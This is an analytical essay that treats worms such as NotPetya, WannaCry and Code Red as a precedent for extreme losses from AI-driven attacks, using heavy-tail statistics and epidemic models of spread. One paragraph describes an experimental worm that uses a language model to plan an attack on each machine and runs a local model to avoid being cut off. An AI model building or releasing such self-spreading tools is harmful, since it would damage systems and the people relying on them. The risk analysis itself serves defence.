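# Self-propagating malware as a precedent for extreme harm from AI-driven attacks

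## Worms, wipers and the meaning of a heavy tail

NotPetya was self-spreading malicious software that the Russian military released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, according to the American, British and Ukrainian governments. Its makers apparently meant it to spread only within its victims' networks, but those victims included multinational companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, whose networks reached around the world. *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the online legal toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, estimates the loss at more than $10 billion. A week after the release, the attackers had collected about $10,000 in ransom. In February 2018 the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

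Self-propagating malware is the closest thing to a track record for judging whether AI-driven attacks could do extreme harm. The record mostly shows financial losses rather than deaths. *Petya Ransomware*, the alert on NotPetya from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the consequences of infection as lost information, interrupted operations, the cost of restoring systems, and damage to reputation. NotPetya also posed some physical danger, since it affected health care and took the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl offline. But researchers fit their curves to dollar losses, and those figures alone can't support a forecast of deaths.

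### Kinds of malware

Malware is a program that someone secretly puts into a computer system to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise undermine the system's security. Some types are named for how they spread. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines a virus as malware that inserts copies of itself into other programs or files, often staying inactive until a user opens one of them. A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from one machine to another without a human directing each step.

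Other names describe what the program does once it has arrived. Ransomware, as defined in CISA's *Ransomware 101*, encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a secret key, and the attackers then demand payment to decrypt them. A wiper destroys data permanently, usually for reasons other than money. *A Closer Look At Wiper Malware* (2022), a bulletin from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, explains that some wipers damage the parts of a disk that a computer needs to start, while others overwrite files and any backups.

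A single program can fit several of these categories. NotPetya spread as a worm and displayed a ransom note, but CISA found no evidence of a link between the encryption key and each victim's identification code, so the attackers may have been unable to restore the files of anyone who paid. This makes it a wiper disguised as ransomware. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote in 2013 that many, if not most, instances of malware already combined methods, and they advised organisations not to spend much time sorting incidents into types.

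Whether a program spreads by itself still matters a good deal for forecasting. Most of the wipers that attackers used against Ukraine in early 2022 did not, and CSA describes them as apparently aimed specifically at Ukrainian organisations. But one of them disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Ukraine and the rest of Europe, which cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. An attack can evidently do harm beyond its target without copying itself if enough customers depend on the same service.

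Worms commonly break into machines using an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to gain control. A patch is a software update that closes the flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, point out that the danger usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers then have more reason to write exploits for it. Owners may still delay because the patch doesn't exist yet, the vendor has stopped supporting the product, or the organisation has to test the update and wait until it can switch the system off. Fifteen weeks before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released the patch for the flaws that the malware exploited. NotPetya also spread with stolen login details, which CISA judged the more effective method in most cases, so a patched machine on an infected network was not necessarily safe.

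### What a heavy tail is

The "tail" of a loss distribution is its far end, which contains the rare, very large losses. By the usual definition, a tail is heavy if it falls off more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) applies this definition to cyber losses.

Suppose one cyber incident in ten costs more than $1 million. If losses follow an exponential distribution, each additional $1 million cuts the probability tenfold, so the chance of a loss above $10 million is one in ten billion. If they follow a power law, the chance of a loss above x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by the same factor. The exponent a is called the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a tail index of 0.7, that factor is about five. About one in five losses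 above $1 million would then also exceed $10 million, compared with one in a billion under the exponential distribution.

The table gives the expected number of incidents, out of 1,000, that exceed each size, assuming the power laws hold from $1 million upwards.

| Loss above | Exponential | Power law, tail index 1.5 | Power law, tail index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
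| $10 million | 0.0000001 | 3 | 20 |
| $100 million | practically none | 0.1 | 4 |
| $1 billion | practically none | 0.003 | 0.8 |

Both power laws are heavy-tailed, but they differ by a factor of about 250 at a billion dollars. Not every heavy tail is a power law, either. The physicist Mark Newman's survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives examples of quantities that vary widely but follow other curves, such as the sizes of forest fires, which may follow a power law only up to a point and then drop away faster.

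A loss distribution with a heavy tail has a finite average only if its tail index is above 1. Losses can be sorted into tenfold bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. With a tail index of 0.7, losses in each band are ten times larger than those in the band below but only about five times rarer, so each band adds about twice as much to the average and the sum grows without limit. At an index of exactly 1, they are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount and the sum still grows without limit. Above 1, each band adds less than the one below it, and the sum approaches a finite total.

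The St Petersburg lottery, the example used in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), illustrates the borderline case. A player tosses a coin until it comes up tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice the last and half as likely, so each adds one dollar to the expected winnings. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

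The average of any list of real losses is finite. As Newman explains, an infinite mean signifies that this average is a poor guide to the average of the next list, because occasionally a single enormous event outweighs everything before it. Collecting more data does not make the average settle. With a tail index of 0.7, a list with ten times as many incidents will typically have a largest loss about 27 times bigger and an average nearly three times higher.

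Losses cannot have a truly infinite mean, however, because they have an upper limit. A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, and no war can kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, show formally that any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, even when the data suggest an infinite one. The data mislead because recorded events lie far below the limit, where a tail that eventually stops looks the same as one that goes on for ever.

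A ceiling on losses makes the average finite, but the average then depends on an assumption about events that nobody has seen. If incidents above $1 million follow the power law with index 0.7, and any loss beyond the ceiling is counted as equal to it, the average incident costs about $50 million with a ceiling of $10 billion and about $210 million with a ceiling of $1 trillion. With a ceiling of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the average is about $830 million. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, warn that results obtained by cutting off the tail often vary greatly with how it is cut. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on the practical ground that they often fit observed losses better, which seems reasonable as long as nobody takes "infinite" literally.

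### From worms to AI-driven attacks

The argument for treating worms as a precedent for extreme harm from AI can be set out as four claims:

1. Automated spread separates the size of the harm from the attacker's effort and intention.
2. Recorded cyber losses are heavy-tailed.
3. AI automates more of an attack than earlier malware could.
4. AI-driven attacks may therefore produce losses with a heavier tail than the recorded ones.

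The evidence on automated spread consists of case histories and measurements of past outbreaks. If NotPetya's makers meant it to stay on internal networks, it is good evidence that an attack can do more harm than intended. It is weaker evidence that such harm takes little effort, because a good deal of skilled labour, some of it other people's, went into the attack before the automatic part began. The attackers had been inside the tax-software company's systems since at least April 2017, and one of their exploits had leaked from the US National Security Agency, which possibly developed it. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since worms that die out quickly leave little to study.

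Researchers test whether losses are heavy-tailed by fitting curves to databases of incidents. They disagree about how heavy the tail is. Chen and Wang cite tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, which imply an infinite mean, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports mostly infinite-mean losses, but *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports an index significantly above 1. These studies cover cyber incidents in general, so even a very heavy tail in their data would not show that self-spreading malware causes it. The first two claims therefore support each other less than they appear to.

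Evidence of what AI adds comes from experiments and, increasingly, from real incidents. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine it meets, and it spread across a network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. Older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of exploits, so patching those flaws could stop them, but this one does not depend on any single flaw. It also runs a freely downloadable model on the machines it has captured, so no AI company can cut it off by refusing service. The experiment shows that AI can take over work that used to need a human attacker, but not how much damage such a worm would do worldwide.

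The conclusion that AI makes the tail heavier rests on models and expert forecasts, because there is no series of AI-driven outbreaks with losses to fit a curve to. It follows from the other claims only if AI removes whatever kept past outbreaks from growing larger and defenders gain less than attackers from the same tools.

AI would make the tail heavier only if it lowered the tail index. If it merely doubled the number of attacks, losses of every size would become twice as common and the index would stay the same. If it lowered the index from 0.7 to 0.6, the chance that a loss above $1 million also passes $10 million would rise by about a quarter, while the chance that it passes $10 billion would become two and a half times as large. The difference would show up mostly in events on the scale of NotPetya, which are too rare for anyone to notice the change quickly.

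## How a worm spreads and what limits it

A worm spreads much like an infectious disease, because each machine it infects can infect others. The simplest epidemic model, a single equation, fits the early growth of real worms well. The model also explains why infecting 300,000 machines takes an attacker no more work than infecting 300.

### The epidemic equation

Suppose that N machines are vulnerable to a worm and a share i of them already has it. At the very start, each infected machine finds and infects b others per hour. Later, a share i of the vulnerable machines it finds already has the worm, so it adds only b(1 − i) new ones per hour. With N·i machines doing the infecting, the number of new infections in a short time dt is

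N·di = (N·i) · b(1 − i) · dt

Dividing both sides by N·dt gives

di/dt = b·i·(1 − i)

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derives the equation this way for Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001. The derivation assumes that any infected machine could reach any vulnerable one, that b was constant and the same for every machine, and that nobody patched or cleaned a machine during the outbreak.

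The factor i makes growth feed on itself, and the factor 1 − i slows it as uninfected machines run out. Together they produce an S-shaped curve, known as the logistic curve:

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))

Here T is the moment when half the vulnerable population is infected. Long before T, the factor 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/b, or about 0.69/b. The worm spreads fastest at T, when it infects N·b/4 machines per hour. After that, the infected share levels off towards 100%.

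The equation has no term for the attacker's effort. Starting with 1,000 infected machines instead of one saves about ten doublings, so T comes earlier, but the curve still ends at N. Effort matters before the release, when the attacker finds a flaw and writes code to exploit it, because the flaw determines N and the code helps determine b. A larger N also raises b, because an infected machine finds victims faster when there are more of them. A flaw in very popular software therefore gives a worm both more victims and faster growth.

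Code Red shows that a small fix can turn a failed worm into a global outbreak. The first version, released around 12 July 2001, had an error that made its copies duplicate one another's work, so it never infected many machines. A second version appeared a week later with the error corrected and almost no other changes, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in a day.

### Code Red and Slammer

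*Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) counted infected machines by recording which ones tried to contact non-existent computers on a few large monitored networks. The worm's second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, and the count reached 359,104 in less than 14 hours. A logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 1.6 per hour, levelling off at 360,000 machines, fitted the data reasonably well. Staniford and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the rate of probes arriving at one site and got a growth rate of 1.8 per hour.

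With b = 1.6, the doubling time is 0.69/1.6 hours, or 26 minutes. Unchecked exponential growth from one machine to 360,000 would take about 18.5 doublings, or eight hours. The logistic curve reaches only half the population by then and needs another hour and 20 minutes to reach 90%. An outbreak like this looks minor for most of its growth, because fewer than one machine in ten would have the worm for the first six and a half hours.

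The curve also gives a peak of N·b/4, or 2,400 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues measured a peak of just over 2,000, although one of their monitors stopped working at about that time. The curve fits less well near the top, partly because some owners repaired or disconnected their machines and partly because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC. Most of the infections had already happened by then.

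Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a lower bound. They estimate that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), puts b at about 7 per minute.

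| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer, 25 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines counted | 359,104 | 74,856 |
| Initial rate b | 1.6 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Average time for one machine to infect another, 1/b | 37 minutes | 8.6 seconds |
| Doubling time, 0.69/b | 26 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Time from one machine to 90%, by the equation | 9.4 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| Time observed | near saturation in under 14 hours | over 90% within 10 minutes |

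The published doubling times, 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, are longer than those in the table. They appear to be values of 1/b. The number of infected machines doubles sooner than that because each new one starts infecting others immediately.

Slammer followed the logistic curve closely at first, then abruptly fell behind it because its copies used up the bandwidth they needed to spread and some networks failed under the load. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but did not reduce the number of infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

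More elaborate models fit better over longer periods. *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Anil Kumar, 2026) modelled about 20 days of Code Red data with separate equations for congestion and for the defenders' response, plus a neural network to capture whatever the equations missed. Its typical error was about 66% lower than that of a classical equation, but some of that gain comes from the neural network. The improvement over an earlier model that also had one was 39%. The basic equation is good enough for the first day of a fast worm, but a model covering several weeks needs to include people's reactions.

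### Removal and the reproduction number

To include those reactions, suppose that owners clean and patch infected machines at a rate c, so that a machine stays infectious for 1/c hours on average. If s is the share of machines that are still vulnerable and uninfected, the equation becomes

di/dt = b·i·s − c·i

At the start s is close to 1, so an outbreak can grow only if the ratio b/c is above 1, and it shrinks if the ratio is below 1. This ratio is the reproduction number R, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects while nearly all the others are still uninfected.

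R also determines how far a large outbreak spreads. If cleaned machines are immune, the share z of vulnerable machines that ever catch the worm satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). That share is 18% when R is 1.1, 58% when it is 1.5, 80% when it is 2 and 94% when it is 3. Halving a very high R barely changes the final size, but halving an R near the threshold of 1 can prevent most of the infections.

If owners clean their machines but don't patch them, the worm can come back. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but the machine could catch it again as soon as it was back online, and on 19 July many did while their owners were installing the patch. When every cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again, the infected share of the population settles at 1 − 1/R, or half the machines if R = 2.

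*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) tested such models on 15 traces of WannaCry, a worm that spread globally in 2017 until a kill switch cut its spread short. The traces came from running the worm in a virtual environment. A model in which infected machines sometimes go dormant and later resume spreading the worm fitted the traces better than the standard models did. In that model, every dormant machine eventually becomes active again and none recovers while dormant, so dormancy slows an outbreak without changing R.

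To hold R at 1 during an outbreak, defenders would have to clean the average infected machine within 1/b. For Code Red that is 37 minutes, and for Slammer it is less than nine seconds, too short for any response that waits for a person. Patching was much slower than this. From 24 July 2001, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day until the end of the month, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. It rose from 32% to 64% once the worm was spreading again.

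Patching before a worm's release works better, because it reduces both N and b. If owners have patched a share v of the machines, R falls to (1 − v) times its original value, so preventing an outbreak requires v to exceed 1 − 1/R, which is hard to achieve against a fast worm. If infected machines stayed infectious for a day on average, Code Red's R would have been about 38, and owners would have had to patch 97% of machines in advance. Microsoft had released the patch 23 days before the outbreak of 19 July. The patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for about six months before that worm's outbreak.

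Partial patching still slows a worm and reduces the number of machines it can infect. When Code Red returned on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues found that the rate b had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7, which lengthened the doubling time from 23 minutes to an hour. They inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40% of its earlier level. That estimate is probably too low, since Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July figure, and had found only about a third of the machines patched. Because b also depends on the speed of the infected machines and their connections, a fall in b is only a rough measure of patching.

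Counting addresses can overstate the number of infected machines, because internet providers often give the same machine a new address. Between 2 and 16 August the monitors recorded about two million addresses spreading Code Red, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Address totals for outbreaks lasting weeks can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft announced and patched the flaw it used. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Defenders soon took over the web domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. This cut the worm's makers off from those machines almost completely and gave researchers nearly six years of logs of infected machines.

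In the 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues studied, Conficker infections generally rose along a logistic curve, levelled off around the end of 2010 and then declined exponentially, at a median rate of 37% a year. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years, although its makers had long abandoned it. National cleanup campaigns had no measurable effect on the rate of decline.

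The timing of Conficker's peak suggests that the worm mostly ran out of new machines to infect. The patches had been available since early 2009, and the arrests connected with the worm came in 2011, after the decline had started, so neither explains why infections began to fall. Infections also tended to peak earlier in countries where the worm grew faster, which would happen if each country had a limited number of vulnerable machines.

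In December 2008, however, the makers released a version that could also spread without exploiting the original flaw, so the patch no longer guaranteed safety. N is therefore the number of machines that a worm can infect by any of its methods, and its makers can raise it during an outbreak by adding methods.

The data don't allow a reliable estimate of Conficker's reproduction number. Asghari and colleagues found that a standard epidemic model with removal fitted reasonably well, but the model assumed no reinfection, and reinfection was a serious problem in some companies. For some countries, quite different combinations of rates fitted equally well. The researchers instead described the worm's rise and decline with separate curves.

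Machines still infected with Conficker also remained exposed to other attacks. Of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous network of infected machines, 15% also appeared in the Conficker logs. Matching addresses day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, which is still high given how few internet users had either infection.

### Chance and the size of an outbreak

The epidemic equation describes averages, which are a poor guide when only a few machines have the worm. If the owner of the first infected machine happens to switch it off before it infects any others, there is no outbreak, however high R is.

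In a branching process, each infected machine infects a random number of others, each of those does the same, and the outbreak ends if a generation infects no new machines. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) applies this model to worms. An outbreak is certain to die out if R, the average number of new infections per machine, is 1 or less. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with k machines infects an average of k/(1 − R) machines in total, including the original k.

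They used the result to design a defence that would check each machine for infection after it had contacted a set number of addresses. For Code Red, a limit of 10,000 contacts would have brought R down to 0.83. An outbreak that began with ten infected machines would then reach a little under 60 machines on average, and would stay below 150 with 95% probability. A thousand simulated outbreaks closely matched these predictions. Outbreak sizes would therefore vary considerably even when the defence worked as intended.

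When the reproduction number is exactly 1, outbreak sizes vary enormously. The next event is equally likely to be a new infection or the removal of an old one, so the number of infected machines follows a random walk with steps of one. Starting from one infected machine, the chance that this number reaches L before zero is 1/L. A walk that reaches L takes about L² steps, so the outbreak infects roughly L² machines in total. The chance of infecting more than n machines therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n, a power law with a tail index of 1/2.

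*Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics* (Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2012) derives this result exactly. In an unlimited population, half of all outbreaks at the threshold infect only the first machine, but about one in 18 infects more than 100 machines and one in 180 infects more than 10,000. *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (Antal and Krapivsky, 2012) proves that the index does not depend on the details of transmission, as long as all infected individuals are of one type and the number each infects has a mean of 1 and a finite variance. Because the index of 1/2 is below 1, the average outbreak size would be infinite in an unlimited population.

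In a finite population, this tail ends early because a threshold outbreak uses up vulnerable machines as it grows, which pushes its reproduction number below 1. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky estimate that the size of the largest outbreaks increases only as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. For Code Red's 360,000 machines, that is on the order of 5,000, or little more than 1% of the population.

Above the threshold, an outbreak that starts from one machine dies out early with probability 1/R. Otherwise, it spreads until it has reached the share of the population given by the equation for z. The table shows these results for a population of 360,000.

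| Reproduction number | Chance of dying out early | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | certain | 2 on average |
| 0.9 | certain | 10 on average, rarely more than a few hundred |
| 1 | certain | usually a handful, occasionally thousands |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | either a few or about 287,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 5 | either a few or about 357,000 |

Two worms with the same reproduction number (R) of 2 can differ in size by a factor of 100,000 through luck alone. An attacker can improve the odds early on by releasing the worm from more starting points. With R = 2, using ten separate starting points instead of one cuts the chance of early extinction from one in two to about one in 1,000. *An infection process near criticality* (2020) shows that at the threshold, where R = 1, the typical total number of infections grows with the square of the number of starting points, so ten times as many starting points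 lead to an outbreak about 100 times larger. The final size stops depending on how the worm began only when R is well above 1 and the worm has taken hold.

The index of 1/2 is close to the 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang cite for cyber losses, but it describes numbers of machines, not dollars. It is also unclear why worms would be near the threshold. Antal and Krapivsky suggest that diseases may end up near it because public health measures reduce transmission while evolution increases it, and defenders and malware writers could conceivably reach a similar balance. Code Red and Slammer were far above the threshold, since both spread much faster than anyone removed them.

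For the largest outbreaks, the number of vulnerable machines matters more than the threshold law, because a worm with a high reproduction number infects most of the machines it can. Slammer spread almost a hundred times faster than Code Red but appears to have infected far fewer machines. Greater speed leaves defenders less time to patch, but an outbreak larger than Code Red's would have needed more vulnerable machines, whether through a flaw in more widely used software or through several methods of attack. An AI-driven worm that is not tied to any single flaw could therefore infect more machines.

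## How worms went beyond what their makers intended

The size of an outbreak depends mostly on how many machines are vulnerable and how quickly their owners react, neither of which the worm's maker knows in advance. Once the worm is released, its maker usually can't steer or stop it. Control can fail because the code contains an error, because the worm has no way of distinguishing intended victims from everyone else, or because the attackers don't much care who else it hits. Better testing might catch an error, and a more selective worm might spare bystanders, but neither helps when the attackers are indifferent to who gets hit.

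### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, began writing a worm to show how poor the security of computer networks was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals opinion that upheld his conviction, he meant it to spread widely, use very little computing time and escape notice. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), calls it a harmless tool for mapping the network. On either account, Morris did not mean to stop anyone's computer from working.

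Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow that machine down and expose the worm. Morris therefore had the program check whether a machine already had a copy, and move on if the answer was yes. He worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them answer "yes" falsely, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He expected surplus copies to disappear when machines were shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

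The rule could have worked only if copies rarely ran into each other. Suppose nearly every reachable computer already has the worm, and each copy contacts k of them before a shutdown removes it. Each copy then leaves an average of k/7 new copies, so the number of copies grows whenever k is above seven. This average is the reproduction number, applied to copies instead of machines. With a week or two between shutdowns, the number of copies would have grown unless each copy made no more than about one contact a day.

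The true contact rate was far higher. *A Tour of the Worm*, a technical account of the outbreak, describes administrators who tried to kill the worm's processes and found that new ones appeared faster. Restarting a machine didn't help, because it became overloaded again within minutes. The machine must have received dozens of contacts in that time, since after the first copy arrived, only one contact in seven would have added another. A rule of one in a hundred would have raised the break-even point to a hundred contacts, but Morris would still have been guessing at the contact rate.

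He released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help, and programmers at the affected sites had to work out their own fix. Machines crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

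Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the break-in. The court ruled that intentional access was enough. It noted that the 1984 version of the law had stated the required mental state for both access and damage, but that Congress stated it only for access when it rewrote the provision in 1986. Under that reading, someone who deliberately released a worm was responsible for what it did, even if they had badly misjudged its effects. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

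Nobody counted the machines the Morris worm infected, and the figure of 6,000 that histories usually give is a guess. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, recalled in his essay *The Submarine* (2005) that someone guessed there were about 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, and it doesn't belong in the same data series as the counts for Code Red and Slammer, which came from monitored networks.

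### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was meant to sabotage the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) attributes it to American and Israeli intelligence. Its makers wanted to disrupt enrichment without anyone noticing the attack, and Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence indicating that they spent five years developing it.

The worm had separate code for spreading and for doing damage. The spreading code infected ordinary Windows computers because the plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the worm had to reach them through whatever computers and removable drives the staff used. The damaging code acted only where it found particular Siemens industrial controllers running motors configured like those of the centrifuges.

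Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident. The security company Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. Almost none of these could have had the equipment it targeted, and no comparable destruction came to light elsewhere. Its makers largely kept control of what it damaged even after they lost control of its spread, so the number of infected machines is a poor measure of the harm done by such a selective worm.

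The escape ended the attackers' secrecy. A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm in June 2010, and once it was public knowledge, owners could remove it and software companies could fix the flaws it used. The worm's makers had also programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. They had evidently thought about limiting it, but it still infected tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with uranium.

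### WannaCry

In WannaCry's case, the US National Security Agency was the first to lose control, about a month before the worm's release. The agency had found a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software and written an exploit for it, now known as EternalBlue. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that the agency kept the exploit to itself for five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft, reportedly tipped off, had already patched newer versions of Windows. Older versions got a patch only after the leak, and the oldest got none.

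WannaCry appeared in May. Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group with links to Princeton and West Point, lists it as a North Korean operation. Its makers apparently wanted money, since the worm encrypted files and demanded a few hundred dollars in bitcoin. It spread by itself to as many as 10,000 computers an hour, and its victims included FedEx and Britain's National Health Service.

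The worm spread much better than it collected payments, and it failed as a way of making money. Victims had paid only about $140,000 by August 2017, when the attackers emptied the accounts. The worm directed nearly all victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, which made it hard for the attackers to tell who had paid. As word got around, victims had less and less reason to pay.

The worm also contained a check that acted as an off switch. Before attacking from a new machine, it tried to reach a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to monitor infections, which was routine practice, and only learned afterwards that he had stopped the worm. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research institute GovAI,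 put this about seven hours into the attack and describe the switch as accidental. Hutchins guessed that the check was a clumsy attempt to detect researchers' test environments, where any address can appear to answer.

An error can make a worm either more or less harmful. Morris's mistake caused most of the trouble from his worm. WannaCry's makers left in a check that let a stranger turn the worm off by buying a web address. This didn't restore any files, but it prevented a great many new infections.

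WannaCry doesn't seem to have had a specific target, so it's harder to say that it missed one. Anyone with an unpatched machine, including a hospital, could be infected and asked for a ransom. If the makers wanted money from whoever would pay, then hitting a hospital was an ordinary result of the design, and more accurate targeting would not have prevented it.

### NotPetya

NotPetya's makers carefully chose to get in through M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, analyzed the program's updates and found a hidden backdoor in three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The backdoor let the attackers send commands to machines that had installed the updates and collect information from them. Five days after the third update, the attackers used the backdoor to install NotPetya.

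From there the worm spread by itself, using EternalBlue and a version of Mimikatz, a tool that recovers Windows passwords from a computer's memory. The use of Mimikatz also went beyond what its maker intended. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, wrote it to convince Microsoft that its passwords were insecure. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Russian agents coerced him into handing over the code, he then published it so that defenders could study it too, and it became a standard tool for hackers.

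The worm was built to spread only within its victims' own networks, but it still spread beyond Ukraine. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and the worm spread from there to the company's offices and ports around the world because its network had few internal barriers. Maersk's IT managers had already warned about this, and the company had planned and budgeted for a redesign. The redesign never went ahead because it did not count towards the executives' bonuses.

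About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, according to ESET figures that Johansmeyer cites, and CCDCOE gives Ukraine's share of affected systems as 80%. The rest were spread over more than 60 other countries. One of Maschmeyer's interviewees, who had helped several large Ukrainian companies recover, estimated that the worm disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. If that is right, these shares imply that another 125,000 to 170,000 were disabled abroad, but the estimate is one person's extrapolation and the shares come from other data.

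The victims in Russia included the oil company Rosneft, the gas company Gazprom and the bank Sberbank, all controlled by the Russian state. Johansmeyer knows of ten Russian victims by name and assumes there were about twenty.

Nobody found a kill switch that would stop NotPetya everywhere. Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then the worm had done most of its damage. Because NotPetya spread mainly inside networks it had already entered, the outbreak must have ended one network at a time, when the worm ran out of machines it could reach or somebody disconnected the machines.

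### Accident, recklessness or intent

Analysts disagree about whether the attackers wanted NotPetya to spread as far as it did. Maschmeyer thinks they lost control of it. He cites ESET's judgement that the attackers had underestimated how well the malware would spread, and he argues that they could not have worked out where it would go across hundreds of thousands of systems in the few weeks they had. Halstead and Righetti also describe NotPetya as designed to confine the damage to Ukraine.

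Maschmeyer mistakenly cites as evidence a clean update that M.E.Doc sent out days before NotPetya struck, which he says ESET considered an unexpected event for the attackers. ESET's remark was about a clean update on 17 May, which removed the backdoor from most machines a day before the same attackers released an earlier piece of ransomware, XData. The last update before NotPetya, on 22 June, contained the backdoor.

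A second possibility is that the attackers foresaw damage abroad and went ahead anyway. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". ESET's analysis gives some support to this view, because the backdoor collected the official registration number of every organisation whose accounts were on the machine. The attackers could therefore have identified whose computers they controlled and spared the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies, including Russian ones. They couldn't have learned from a registration number how far a company's internal network reached, but they would surely have known that Maersk had computers outside Ukraine.

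Steinberg and colleagues go further and suggest that the attackers wanted some of the foreign damage. In their account, Russia deliberately used foreign companies' interconnected supply chains to punish them for doing business in Ukraine. Maschmeyer considers this reading plausible but finds little tangible evidence for it. He also points out that others have read quite different messages into the attack, such as a demonstration that Russia could undermine faith in public institutions, so if Russia was sending a signal, it was unclear.

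Harm to foreign companies' offices inside Ukraine was close to inevitable because the attackers chose software that firms used to pay Ukrainian taxes, and the attackers may well have welcomed it. The damage to those companies' networks in other countries was foreseeable, but no direct evidence shows that anyone wanted it. It's very hard to believe that Russian military intelligence wanted to hit Rosneft. Recklessness best explains all of this. The attackers had the information to be more careful and didn't use it, but they need not have planned to attack world trade or been completely surprised by what happened.

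What we can infer from NotPetya about future attacks depends on whether its makers intended the damage. If the damage was an accident, attackers can learn from it, and the next worm may have better limits. If the makers were reckless, they will take the same risk again unless the consequences deter them. To the extent that they wanted the damage, NotPetya is not an example of harm beyond what its makers intended.

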